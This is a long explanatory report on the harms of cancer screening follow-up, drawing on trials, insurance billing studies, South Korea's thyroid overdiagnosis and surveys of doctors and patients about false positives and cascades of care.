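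*Short term outcomes of prostate biopsy* (Rosario, Lane and colleagues, 2012) found far more problems by asking the men directly. It followed 1,147 men within ProtecT, a British study comparing prostate cancer treatments. Of the men who answered, 44% reported pain in the 35 days after the biopsy, about 18% reported fever, and two-thirds reported blood in their urine. Most did not consider these symptoms much of a problem, although 5.5% said their fever was. About 10% sought medical advice, and 1.3% were admitted to hospital.

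The difference between 2% and 44% comes mostly from what the researchers counted. PLCO staff looked for medical complications in the men's records, which leave out soreness if the man didn't seek care. Questionnaires capture that soreness, but they also capture symptoms unrelated to the biopsy, and this cohort had no comparison group of men who weren't biopsied. Hospital admissions are hard to overlook, so about 1 in 80 is a reasonable estimate of the admission rate for biopsies of that period.

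That rate applies to everyone who has a biopsy, including men without cancer. A programme that leads to 1,000 biopsies would put about 13 men in hospital before any cancer treatment began, while the initial blood test itself would put almost nobody there.

### What the trials did not count

The trials described so far are unusual in publishing these figures. *Quantification of harms in cancer screening trials* (Heleno, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) examined 57 randomised trials with about 3.4 million participants. It checked whether any publication from each trial gave a number for each of seven harm-related outcomes, but did not assess the quality of those numbers. The table gives six of the seven outcomes, with cancer deaths for comparison.

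| Outcome | Trials with figures for both groups | Trials with figures for at least the screened group |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the cancer | 47 (82%) | 47 (82%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 34 (60%) | 34 (60%) |
| Invasive procedures | 27 (47%) | 46 (81%) |
| Physical complications | 11 (19%) | 20 (35%) |
| Psychological harm | 5 (9%) | 8 (14%) |
| Overdiagnosis | 4 (7%) | 4 (7%) |
| False positives | 2 (4%) | 18 (32%) |

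The 4% figure makes the reporting of false positives look worse than it was, as Heleno and colleagues acknowledge. People who never take a test can't get a false positive from it, so figures for the screened group alone are often enough. The National Lung Screening Trial could report false positives in both groups because its comparison group had chest X-rays. Even so, about two-thirds of the trials gave no number for false positives in either group.

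The figure for overdiagnosis also needs qualifying, because some trials were too short to measure it and others compared two tests with no unscreened group. Heleno and colleagues therefore looked separately at 12 trials with long follow-up, an unscreened group and more cancers among the screened. Only two of the 12 gave an estimate of overdiagnosis in their results, and two more gave one in their discussion sections.

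Later estimates of overdiagnosis are often imprecise. Voss, Krag and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of overdiagnosis in randomised trials of cancer screening*, blame inadequate trial design and inconsistent definitions and methods. *Screening for lung cancer*, a 2025 review, pools three trials that compared CT scans with no screening. The screened groups had 5% more lung cancers, but the plausible range is from 12% fewer to 25% more, which is consistent with no overdiagnosis or a good deal of it.

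The Heleno review covers publications up to 2012. Reporting may have improved since then, but a newer review gives little sign of it for bowel cancer. In *Physical harms in colorectal cancer screening*, Bie, Martiny and colleagues (2025) listed 17 types of physical harm that can occur while doctors examine the bowel, from perforation and bleeding to sleep disturbance, and checked 24 randomised trials against the list. The typical trial reported four of the 17, and the most thorough reported eight. Of the 15 trials with a protocol, seven either departed from it on harms or had not specified in it how they would report them. Systematic reviews, which doctors and guideline panels rely on, reported a median of three types of harm.

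Caution is needed here too, because many of the 24 trials are old and the list of 17 comes from the same research group's earlier review. Leaving out dizziness is also less worrying than leaving out perforations. But if trials don't report a harm, reviewers who add up the published results will tend to underestimate it.

### Can trials show where most of the harm comes from?

These gaps make it impossible to rank the sources of harm for most screening tests from trials alone, because a ranking needs a number for each source in a common unit. Only 11 of the 57 trials reported physical complications for both groups, and Heleno and colleagues counted complications of the test and of the follow-up together. Only a few trials measured worry or overdiagnosis. Anyone who says that follow-up is "the main" source of harm is partly guessing at the missing numbers.

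The missing numbers might strengthen the claim. For a blood test or a scan, overdiagnosis and the distress of a false positive are both harms of the follow-up, so a trial that ignores them makes the follow-up look safer than it is. Distress may add little, since Andrykowski (2017), in *Psychological and Behavioral Impact of Participation in Ovarian Cancer Screening*, judges it generally modest and short-lived. But trials also neglect small, common harms of the test itself, such as pain during a scan. In UKCTOCS, 3.5% of women reported moderate or severe pain during the ultrasound. If that share held across the whole ultrasound group, about 30 women had such pain for every one who had a serious surgical complication.

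A few researchers have tried to put the stages on a single scale. *Disutility associated with cancer screening programs*, a 2019 review, collects estimates of how much each stage reduces quality of life, mainly for cervical, breast and prostate screening. The estimated loss from the initial test is at most 0.0013 of a quality-adjusted life year, or about half a day of full health. The estimated loss from the tests after a positive result ranges from zero to 0.26 of a year. Only one study estimated the effect of treatment, which it put at a reduction in quality of life of 0.09 to 0.27 for as long as it lasts. These estimates favour the claim, but some rest on the researchers' assumptions rather than patients' answers, and the range for follow-up tests starts at zero.

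The trials do support the narrower claim that when the test is a blood sample or an ultrasound, nearly all of the recorded serious physical injury comes from the follow-up. PLCO and UKCTOCS show this for ovarian screening, and the biopsy figures suggest the same for PSA testing. The lung screening trial counted complications of the workup but could not count cancers that radiation may cause decades later, so it is still unclear how the harm from the scan compares with the harm from the follow-up.

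## Billing records and cancer registers

Most screening trials recorded little of what happened after a positive result. Insurers have a fuller record of ordinary care, because nearly every test, visit and operation produces a bill. Researchers can use these bills to follow hundreds of thousands of people after a test. But doctors and patients chose the test instead of researchers assigning it at random, so the people who had it may differ from those who didn't.

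### How the billing studies work

Each bill has a code for the service and a code for the diagnosis behind it. Researchers choose a low-value test, one that guidelines advise against for a certain group because it seldom helps them, and exclude anyone whose bills show a symptom or disease that would justify the test. This makes the tested and untested groups more alike and reduces the chance that patients needed the follow-up care anyway.

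Next, they list the services that could plausibly follow from the test and count them over a fixed period in both groups. They adjust for recorded differences such as age and other illnesses, then subtract the untested group's rate from the tested group's to estimate the cascade. As in the trials, the untested group provides the background rate.

The main weakness is confounding, where some other difference between the groups produces the gap. For example, a doctor who hears a heart murmur might order both an electrocardiogram (ECG), a painless recording of the heart's electrical activity, and an ultrasound of the heart. If the doctor never enters a code for the murmur, the bills will look as though a routine ECG led to the ultrasound, and statistical adjustment can't correct this because it only accounts for recorded differences.

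### Heart tests before cataract surgery

Cataract surgery replaces the clouded lens of an eye and is one of the safest operations. Routine testing beforehand doesn't make it safer, but many American doctors still order an ECG. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, studied 110,183 patients aged 66 or over who had the surgery under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. None had a recorded diagnosis of heart disease in the previous year. About 11% had an ECG before the operation. The comparison group had no ECG, stress test or heart ultrasound before surgery.

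Of the people who had an ECG, 15.9% had at least one possible cascade event, such as a heart scan or a visit to a cardiologist, in the next 90 days. Unlike the figures in the table, this percentage isn't adjusted for care they would have had anyway.

| Per 100 people, over 90 days | ECG | No ECG | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tests | 29.5 | 19.9 | 8.0 |
| First visits to a cardiologist | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
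| New heart diagnoses | 10.4 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| Treatments | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Hospital stays for heart problems | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| All events | 50.4 | 37.0 | 10.9 |

People who had no ECG had events at nearly three-quarters of the rate in the ECG group. The ECG group had about 11 more events per 100 people, or 5 more if every further heart test before the operation was part of preparing for surgery. Most of the extra events were tests, and very few were treatments.

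The extra care cost up to $565 per person tested, or about $35 million a year across Medicare, compared with $3.3 million for the ECGs themselves. However, total Medicare spending on the ECG group, for any condition, was $1,707 higher per person over the same 90 days. An ECG seems unlikely to have caused all of that difference. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that cascades may have spread into areas they didn't expect, or that the people who got an ECG were sicker in ways the bills don't show. If they were sicker, part of the $565 is also due to illness rather than the test.

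Some details do suggest that the ECG led to the extra events. The extra events peaked within two weeks of it. Cardiologist visits billed for an unspecified "abnormal finding" were about three times as common in the ECG group (1.0 versus 0.3 per 100 people), and people without symptoms usually get an abnormal finding only from a test.

Koka (2020), a cardiologist in Philadelphia, criticizes the study in a blog post, *Low Value Testing and Unmet Cascades*. He argues that doctors do the minimum of billing and often leave out codes for symptoms, so a sensible test for chest pain can be counted as waste. Only about one patient in ten had an ECG, which makes it more likely that doctors picked those patients for a reason. The criticism is fair, and Ganguli and colleagues list the same problem among their study's limitations.

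His other argument is weaker. He calculates that 13% of the people who had an ECG turned out to have an important heart condition that a specialist decided to treat, which would make the ECG well worth doing. But that figure counts the 1,717 people who had further testing or treatment for a possible heart problem. Only 40 people with a possible cascade had a heart treatment, and new heart diagnoses were only 1.2 per 100 higher than in the comparison group. Some of those diagnoses may have helped the patient, but billing records can't show how many.

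### Routine tests at wellness visits

Medicare also pays for a yearly check-up called the annual wellness visit. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing*, examined 75,275 people who had one in 2014. They defined healthy more strictly this time, excluding people with a relevant chronic condition, a relevant symptom within a week of the visit, or one of the same tests in the previous six months, which left only 10% of the people who had a visit. Nearly one in five of these healthy people had an ECG, a urine test, or a blood test for thyrotropin, the hormone that regulates the thyroid.

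After adjustment, there were 6.1 extra events per 100 people in the 90 days after an ECG and 5.4 after a urine test. People who had the thyroid test had 1.0 fewer events per 100 than people who didn't, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 1.7 fewer.

A blood test can hardly prevent medical care, so the negative figure probably means that the people who got the thyroid test were a little healthier, or less inclined to see doctors, than the comparison group. Total Medicare spending fits this explanation. Before adjustment, spending over the 90 days was about $250 lower for people who had the thyroid test than for those who didn't, and about $1,000 higher for people who had the ECG. Ganguli and colleagues trace less than $10 of spending a person to the ECG cascade. Some of the excess after the ECG may therefore come from differences between the people who got it and those who didn't.

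The thyroid finding doesn't prove the test is harmless either, because the main analysis left out repeat thyroid tests and the billing data don't cover new prescriptions. If doctors usually respond to an abnormal thyroid result by repeating the test or prescribing a daily pill, the study would miss most of the cascade.

These cascades also cost much less than those in the cataract study. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that, nationally, the three tests and their cascades cost $34.3 million a year, and that the cascades account for only 26% of this. One reason for the difference is probably that the cataract study counted hospital stays as cascade events, while the wellness study left them out of its main cost estimate because they are rare and expensive, so a few can change the result a lot. Adding them would raise the cost by about $41 per person tested, but the plausible range runs from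 a saving of $50 to an extra cost of $132.

### PSA tests in men over 70

The USPSTF advises against PSA screening for men aged 70 and over, who are more likely to die of something else before a slow prostate cancer harms them. Kim and colleagues found that 384,058 of 995,442 men of that age in private Medicare plans had the test between 2016 and 2018. They excluded men who already had prostate cancer or a raised PSA in the previous year.

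About 63% of the tested men had at least one follow-up service. Usually this was another PSA test, which half of them had and which in many cases may have been the next routine test rather than a reaction to the last one. The more informative figures are the 5.5% who had a biopsy and the 2.4% who had an operation to remove the prostate. The initial tests cost $3.8 million and the follow-up $22.0 million, or about $6 for every dollar of testing. The operations made up two-thirds of the follow-up cost, so the spending, like the injuries, was concentrated among the few people who reached the last stage of follow-up.

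The $6 figure covers services in tested men only. Kim and colleagues did not subtract the biopsies and operations that similar men have without a screening test, which tends to make the figure too high. They also left out office visits and hospital fees, which makes it too low.

Kim and colleagues did compare total spending with that of untested men. Yearly spending rose by $5,980 among the tested men from before a doctor's visit to after it, $310 less than the $6,290 rise among the untested. The PSA test is unlikely to have saved money. The tested men were younger and had cost about $3,600 less in the year before the visit. The study weighted the groups to make them more alike, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that severity of illness and patients' preferences may still have differed.

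This comparison would also have difficulty detecting the cascade. The $22.0 million comes to about $57 per tested man, while the men's medical spending averaged about $18,000 a year. The uncertainty around the $310 is about $175 either way, about three times the effect the comparison would have to find.

The table puts the cost estimates side by side.

| Test | Follow-up cost per $1 spent on the test | Untested people's care subtracted? | Hospital stays included? |
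|---|---|---|---|
| ECG before cataract surgery | about $11 | Yes | Yes |
| ECG at a wellness visit | $0.42 | Yes | No |
| Urine test at a wellness visit | $1.85 | Yes | No |
| Thyroid test at a wellness visit | nothing measurable | Yes | No |
| PSA test in men of 70 and over | about $6 | No | No |

The ratio depends heavily on the price of the test, so a $4 urine test can have a high ratio even if its cascade is small. It also measures only money. None of these studies counted complications, worry or lost time, so they can't show how many patients the follow-up hurt. They do show that follow-up often costs more than the test, and they suggest that the test causes some of that follow-up.

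### Thyroid screening in South Korea

South Korea's national insurance database covers almost the whole population, so it provides evidence on injuries. The thyroid gland, in the front of the neck, makes a hormone that controls how fast the body uses energy. Many people have small papillary cancers in it that never cause symptoms but can show up on an ultrasound scan.

In 1999 South Korea's government launched a national cancer screening programme. It didn't include the thyroid, but doctors and hospitals offered a neck scan as an extra for $30 to $50. The rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses rose about 15-fold in two decades, while the death rate stayed the same (The ASCO Post, *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*). *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) drew international attention to this result. Welch told The ASCO Post that hospitals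 already owned the machines and could make a fair amount of money from the biopsies that followed. The economic burden of thyroid cancer rose from $257 million in 2000 to $1,724 million in 2010 (Medical Xpress, *Screening to blame for thyroid cancer 'epidemic' in South Korea*, 2016).

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, used the insurance database and death records to count cases from 2006 to 2015, and found that about 93% of patients had surgery. Patients whose whole thyroid is removed must take thyroid hormone for life. The operation can also damage the nerves of the vocal cords or the parathyroid glands, four tiny glands beside the thyroid that control blood calcium. Ahn, Kim and Welch cite insurance claims from more than 15,000 operations, after which 11% of patients had underactive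 parathyroid glands and 2% had vocal-cord paralysis.

Kang and colleagues counted only patients who needed care for these two problems more than a month after surgery, to leave out temporary symptoms.

| Year | New diagnoses | Patients with complications | Deaths from thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15,943 | 3,043 | 322 |
| 2009 | 32,480 | 5,654 | 342 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 6,937 | 358 |
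| 2013 | 42,818 | 7,694 | 379 |
| 2015 | 25,165 | 4,294 | 331 |

Over the ten years, about 55,000 people had a complication and about 3,500 died of thyroid cancer. Surgery almost certainly caused most of these complications, since both conditions are rare in people who haven't had neck surgery. The scan uses no radiation or needle, so essentially all the physical harm came from the follow-up. The counts don't show how many of the injured people needed the operation.

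Treatment often went beyond surgery. Of the 434,228 patients in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024), 66% had the whole thyroid removed and 44% had radioactive iodine, which destroys any remaining thyroid tissue. About 92% took thyroid hormone for more than three months.

In 2014 eight Korean doctors published an open letter blaming ultrasound screening for the surge. The press took up the story and, according to Lit Hub's *How Overdiagnosing Can Go Terribly Wrong*, thyroid cancer operations fell by 35% in the next year. Kang and colleagues report that between 2013 and 2015 diagnoses fell by 41% and the number of people with complications fell by 44%, a drop of 3,400 people.

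The letter may not explain all of the decline. The Korean Thyroid Association had already advised doctors in 2010 to do fewer needle biopsies, and diagnoses dipped slightly in 2013. It is also unclear whether people stopped having scans or doctors stopped following up on the results. Kang and colleagues' survey data on screening end in mid-2014, when about 19% of adults reported a thyroid check in the previous two years. If people kept having scans but doctors stopped doing biopsies, most of the harm disappeared without any change in the test.

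### What flat deaths can and cannot prove

The Korean figures have no randomised comparison group. They compare the country at different times, and incomes, medical care and other things also changed in those years. The case that screening caused the surge rests on several patterns that would be hard to explain otherwise.

The size of the tumours is one sign that screening drove the rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses in Korea. MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions* describes a review of the records of 5,796 Korean patients. Diagnoses rose 6.4-fold between 1999 and 2008, and tumours under 20 millimetres, found mainly by screening, made up 94% of the increase. *A decade of thyroidology* also notes that Korean regions with more screening had more diagnoses.

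Comparing income groups is another way to check for overdiagnosis. In 2012 the richest fifth of Koreans had 75% more thyroid cancer diagnoses than the poorest fifth, and about twice as many reported a recent thyroid check. Yet the poorest were the most likely to die of the disease. Kang and colleagues also looked at lung cancer and stroke, which doctors seldom overdiagnose, and found that richer people had fewer cases and fewer deaths. The rich may truly have had more thyroid cancer, but that would reverse the pattern for lung cancer and stroke, and the additional cases would have to have caused no extra deaths.

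The fall after 2013 is the most persuasive evidence, because an environmental cause such as radiation would not have disappeared within two years of a newspaper debate.

Whether the extra cancers were harmless is a separate question. Welch argues that if screening were saving lives, deaths would have fallen, or risen more slowly as the disease spread, instead of staying flat. If the new cases were dangerous, treatment would have had to prevent as many deaths as they would otherwise have added, year after year. That is possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, and overdiagnosis explains both the rise in cases and the flat deaths without it.

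A flat death count can't rule out a small benefit. South Korea had between 322 and 382 thyroid cancer deaths a year in this period. If screening had prevented a tenth of them, that would be about 35 deaths a year, which would be hard to see in a total that varies by 60. Slow-growing cancers may also take decades to kill, so a benefit could still appear later. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a recent review, notes that no randomised trial has confirmed that thyroid screening works, and without one this uncertainty will remain. But few people would accept a benefit of that size if they were told before the scan that 3,000 to 7,700 people a year would have complications of surgery and many more would take hormone pills for life.

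Flat death rates also don't show which patients were overdiagnosed. Some of the 44,174 people diagnosed in 2012 had cancers that would have killed them, and scans may have saved some of those people. Since 2014, there has been concern that doctors who now look less hard will miss such cases. Kim, Choi and colleagues found 0.76 deaths per 1,000 patients a year among those diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. They suggest that doctors may be overlooking high-risk patients.

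That reading is possible, but much of the rise could come from counting deaths per patient rather than per inhabitant. If doctors stop diagnosing harmless cancers, the same number of deaths is spread over fewer patients, and the rate per patient rises although nobody is worse off. The diagnosis rate fell by a little under half, which could nearly double the death rate per patient. Follow-up time also matters. Patients diagnosed in 2018 were followed for at most two years, and the most aggressive cancers kill early, so the yearly death rate for these patients looks high compared with that of patients followed for six years.

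The two effects may not explain the whole increase. Deaths within the first year after diagnosis, which don't depend on the length of follow-up, were also higher among patients diagnosed from 2015 to 2018 than among those diagnosed from 2012 to 2014. But Kim, Choi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which thyroid cancer deaths per inhabitant kept falling after the drop in diagnoses, until the late 2010s. If doctors had begun to miss many dangerous cancers, that rate should eventually rise.

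## What patients and physicians report

Billing records include a heart scan but not the worry, lost time and strain on families that can come with it, so researchers have to ask the people involved. Surveys show that these burdens are common, but are much less useful for judging how large each one is.

### A survey of American internists

In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) asked internists, doctors who specialise in the medical care of adults, about cascades that began with an incidental finding. In early 2019 they emailed 991 members of a panel that the American College of Physicians keeps to represent its membership, offering $10 and sending six reminders. Of the 443 who completed the survey, 67 were ineligible, for example because they did not mainly see outpatients. That left 376 doctors, a response rate of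 44.7% after allowing for non-respondents who would also have been ineligible.

Almost all of the doctors (99.4%) had seen a cascade. In all, 91% had seen at least one that found something important and treatable, such as a chronic condition or a cancer, and about 94% had seen at least one that did not. The fruitless cascades were more frequent, with 31% of the doctors seeing one at least monthly, compared with 15% for the useful ones.

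| Harm from cascades | Doctors who reported it |
|---|---|
| **To patients** | |
| Psychological harm | 68% |
| Burden of treatment | 65% |
| Strain on their finances | 58% |
| Unhappiness with their care | 28% |
| Injury or other physical harm | 16% |
| Strained relationships | 9% |
| Death | 0.2% |
| **To the doctors themselves** | |
| Wasted time and effort | 69% |
| Frustration | 53% |
| Anxiety | 45% |

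These are percentages of doctors, not patients, so a doctor who remembers one frightened patient in a career counts as much as one who sees a frightened patient every week. The table therefore doesn't show that psychological harm is four times as common as physical harm, and it doesn't measure how bad either was.

The doctors also described their most recent cascade, which gives a rate of harm per cascade. Of the cascades that found nothing important, 87% harmed the patient or the doctor, as did 82% of those that found something. Finding something important evidently did little to prevent harm. These figures count a doctor's frustration as harm, so they are much higher than the share of patients who were hurt. Ganguli and colleagues also suspect that doctors remember dramatic cases best, which would overstate both harmful cascades and useful ones. About half of the initial tests were diagnostic,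 so the answers don't describe screening alone.

The doctors' reasons for continuing to follow up are probably the most valuable part of the survey, because billing records don't include them. The most common reason was that the finding seemed important (59%), followed by the norms of the practice or community (44%), fear of a lawsuit (31%) and a request from the patient (20%). Only about 2% of the doctors had ever been sued for failing to follow up an incidental finding. More than half knew of no guideline for the finding, and a third thought the first test might not have been appropriate.

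Only 16% of doctors thought that changing how insurers pay them would help. Ganguli and colleagues think this fits the view that money doesn't drive cascades, but doctors may not notice, or may not want to admit, any effect of income on their decisions.

The survey also can't detect overdiagnosis. If a cascade found a small cancer and a surgeon removed it, the doctor would report an important finding, whether or not the patient needed the operation.

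### Two studies of false positives

Patients can describe their own distress, but studies differ on how long it lasts after a false positive. Brodersen and Siersma (2013), in *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography*, followed Danish women for three years and found lasting effects. Gareen, Duan and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Lung Cancer Screening Results on Participant Health-Related Quality of Life*, found no significant effect among participants in the National Lung Screening Trial.

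| | Danish breast screening | American lung screening |
|---|---|---|
| People with a false positive | 272 | 1,024 |
| Comparison group | 864 women with normal mammograms | 1,381 people with negative scans or X-rays |
| Questionnaire | Specific to breast screening | General health and general anxiety |
| Timing | At recall, then 1, 6, 18 and 36 months after the final diagnosis | 1 and 6 months after the screening test |
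| Participants with a positive result who had cancer | 39% | 6% |

The Danish questionnaire, based on interviews with women who had had a false positive, covered 12 outcomes, including anxiety, sleep, sexuality and relationships. When women came back for further tests, those who turned out to be healthy scored 5.8 points higher on an 18-point anxiety scale than women with normal mammograms. Those who turned out to have cancer scored 6.2 points higher. The similarity makes sense because neither group knew yet whether they had cancer. For the healthy women, the gap fell to about 2.4 points a month after the all-clear, 1.1 points at six months and 0.9 points at three years.

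A gap of 0.9 points is slightly less than the effect of changing one of six answers from "not at all" to "a bit". This average effect is small, though a few women may have been badly affected. At three years, the women with false positives were worse off on all 12 outcomes, but only four of the differences met Brodersen and Siersma's strict statistical threshold.

The study's most striking claim is that, six months after diagnosis, a false positive had changed women's inner calm and outlook on life as much as breast cancer had. The figures support this for inner calm, but less clearly for outlook on life. There, women with cancer had changed by 2.9 points more than women with normal results, and women with false positives by 1.7 points more. The difference between the cancer and false-positive groups narrowly missed the strict threshold for statistical significance, so it is hard to call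 the changes equal.

These two scales also count any change, for better or worse. A woman who appreciates life more after a scare scores high, and so does a woman who has become more pessimistic. Brodersen and Siersma argue that such gains are not a benefit of screening, because screening caused both the fear and the relief. Their argument is reasonable, but a high score still isn't always a sign of suffering.

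The Danish women first filled in the questionnaire after their mammogram, so some of the gap may have existed before the screening. Still, *Predictors for psychosocial consequences of screening for liver diseases* cites another Danish study that supports the finding over 14 years.

Gareen and colleagues used two general questionnaires, one on physical and mental health and one on current anxiety. People with a false positive did not differ significantly from people with a negative result on either questionnaire, at one month or at six. Neither did the 344 people with a significant incidental finding. This is a useful check on the internists' memories, because doctors may well remember the patients who took such news badly even if most coped.

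The questionnaires could detect distress when it was large. At both times, people with lung cancer scored about 4 points lower on mental health than people with a negative result. Researchers conventionally treat a difference of 3 to 5 points as large enough to matter to patients.

### Why the findings differ

The length of follow-up doesn't explain the disagreement. The Danish gap was largest in the first six months, the period Gareen and colleagues covered. The lung participants arguably had more reason to worry at that stage, because some were still waiting to learn whether a spot on the lung would grow. But waiting may matter less than one would expect. In *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015) compared Danish women who got the all-clear at the recall visit with women who waited longer, some more than four months,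 and found no significant difference on the breast screening questionnaire.

The choice of questionnaire explains more of the disagreement between studies. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed Norwegian women 18 months after screening. Of those with a false positive, 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of those with a negative result, yet the two groups reported the same overall quality of life. Gareen and colleagues cite a Dutch lung trial with a similar pattern, in which people with unclear scans were more distressed about lung cancer but had no worse general quality of life. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* also suggests that the choice of questionnaire may explain the conflicting results on mammograms.

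Gareen and colleagues left out questions about lung cancer to limit the burden on participants. They argue that a severe effect would have shown up in the general scores. They are probably right about a severe effect on most people, but a nagging fear of one disease could easily go unnoticed.

Expectations may matter too. The lung trial had told participants that up to half of them might get a false positive. A smaller study, which did find a difference in anxiety, had told its participants to expect a rate of 25%, and Gareen and colleagues suggest that this may explain the discrepancy. A positive lung scan was also common and usually a false alarm, while Danish clinics recalled only about 2% of the women they screened. Of the recalled women in the study, 39% had cancer, so a woman who was recalled had good reason to be frightened.

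People who join trials may also differ from those screened outside them. Kummer, Waller and colleagues (2020) warn in *Psychological outcomes of low-dose CT lung cancer screening* that trial results could therefore be a poor guide to distress in ordinary screening.

Some lasting worry after a false positive may be justified. The Hospitalist (2023) reports a Swedish study in which women with a false-positive mammogram were 61% more likely to develop breast cancer over the next 20 years than women without one, though the false positive didn't cause those cancers.

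### Ovarian screening

Andrykowski reviewed ten studies of ovarian screening and found a similar pattern. After a false positive, women usually worried more about ovarian cancer, but their general anxiety and depression mostly stayed the same. In the Kentucky programme, 375 women with a false positive were still more distressed about ovarian cancer four months later than 375 similar women with normal results.

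The UKCTOCS researchers sent questionnaires to about 22,000 women with abnormal results. General psychological problems increased only among women who had the more intensive repeat tests, such as a second blood test together with a scan. This is consistent with harm from the follow-up, but those women also had the more alarming results, which may themselves have upset them.

One small study of women at raised risk of ovarian cancer did find a marked fall in general mental health. Scores on the mental health scale used in the lung study fell by 6.4 points among the 52 women with at least one abnormal result, and by less than one point among the others. Andrykowski points out that the analysis ignored when each false positive happened, which makes it hard to attribute the decline to the abnormal results.

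Worry can also lead to surgery. In a British programme for women with a high inherited risk, those who had a false positive had more than four times the odds of dropping out, mainly because they chose to have their ovaries removed. The operation may have been a sensible choice for women at that level of risk.

Among 560 women in Kentucky, distress about ovarian cancer fell and positive mood rose over the four months after a normal scan. Far more women get normal results than false positives, so a small benefit to each woman with a normal result could outweigh the distress that false positives cause. But the offer of screening may have caused some of the fear that the scan relieved.

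### When the cancer is real

*The Psychological Impact of Screen‐Detected Cancer* covers 31 studies of people whose positive result was true. A diagnosis through screening seemed to cause a small or moderate, brief rise in distress. Of the studies that compared these patients with people diagnosed in other ways, usually because of symptoms, 16 found no difference and 11 found that the screened patients fared slightly better. The studies used 31 different measures, so the reviewers could not combine the results into one estimate.

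This is reassuring for people whose cancer would have surfaced anyway, because they would have faced the diagnosis sooner or later. Overdiagnosed people would never have become cancer patients without screening, so the fair comparison for them is with people who have no cancer. In the Danish study, women with breast cancer still scored 2.2 points higher on the anxiety scale after three years than women with normal mammograms, about two and a half times the gap for women with false positives. If overdiagnosed women feel much the same as other women with breast cancer, overdiagnosis causes considerably more distress per woman than a false positive does.

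### Who carries the burdens

| Who | What they carry | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Injury, worry, treatment, lost time, part of the bill | Injuries and worry, but rarely lost time |
| Family | Worry, time spent helping, strained relationships | Only what patients and doctors say about them |
| Physician | Time, frustration, anxiety, fear of lawsuits | How many doctors are affected, but not how much time they lose |
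| Insurer | Payments for tests, visits and operations | Dollars, from the bills |

The burden on insurers is the best measured, and taxpayers or premium payers ultimately share it. Patients and families bear most of the rest. More than half of the internists had been through a cascade as a patient's relative, and 39% as the patient, but the survey included no question about the burden on them.

None of the studies described so far measured the cost of a patient's days off work, a relative's time or a doctor's evening phone calls, or the number of other patients who wait longer because a doctor is following up a harmless finding.

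### Why self-reports can't rank the harms

Self-reports are good evidence that a burden exists and of how it feels, and they are the only direct evidence of why doctors keep testing. They can't show whether worry does more total harm than surgery, because that depends on the weight given to worry, as in the worked example. The weight matters a great deal when many people are affected. *How do women experience a false-positive test result from breast screening?* reports that more than 70,000 of the 2.2 million women screened in England in 2016–17 had a false positive.

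What people report also depends on who replies. For the liver study, researchers in Germany sent questionnaires to 5,935 people. Only 9% of those with a negative result and 12% of those with a positive one returned them, and the final sample included 19 people with a positive result. The people who had been most upset may have been the most eager to reply, or they may not have wanted to think about it again.

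Records of what people do next avoid some of these problems. In Norway, 98% of the women with a false-positive mammogram said they would attend another screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites an American analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings in which 77% of women returned after a true negative, but 61% returned after a false positive that led to an early repeat scan. It also cites population data in which a false positive reduced attendance by about 3%. Even the larger drop doesn't prove that the women were distressed, since some may have stayed away because they trusted the test less.

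## Trials that kept the test and changed the follow-up

Surveys, billing records and most screening trials have no group that tested positive and got no follow-up. A few studies come close to having one, because researchers give everyone the same test and vary only what doctors do after a positive result. If one group ends up with less harm than another, the test can't be the reason, because both groups had it.

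These studies measure the difference between two responses, not the total harm of follow-up. If both groups have a biopsy, for example, the comparison leaves out the harm of the biopsy. The studies also don't show whether the test was worth doing. The thyroid and lung studies are weaker evidence because, unlike the two prostate studies below, they did not assign responses at random.

### ProtecT

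ProtecT, the British trial that asked men about their biopsies, mainly compared treatments. Between 1999 and 2009, its researchers gave a PSA test to 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 and diagnosed 2,664 with cancer that had not visibly spread beyond the prostate. Of these, 1,643 agreed to have their treatment chosen at random. The researchers assigned 545 to active monitoring, 553 to surgery to remove the prostate, and 545 to radiotherapy with a few months of hormone-suppressing drugs.

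The monitored men had a PSA test every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. A rise of at least 50% within a year, or any concern from the man or his doctor, led to a review and sometimes to treatment. The schedule included no routine repeat biopsies or MRI scans.

*Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reports results after a median of 15 years. It counts each man in the group he was randomly assigned to, whatever treatment he eventually received.

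| After about 15 years | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Died of any cause | 124 (22.8%) | 117 (21.2%) | 115 (21.1%) |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Started long-term hormone treatment | 69 (12.7%) | 40 (7.2%) | 42 (7.7%) |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy at some point | 333 (61%) | 500 (90%) | 504 (92%) |

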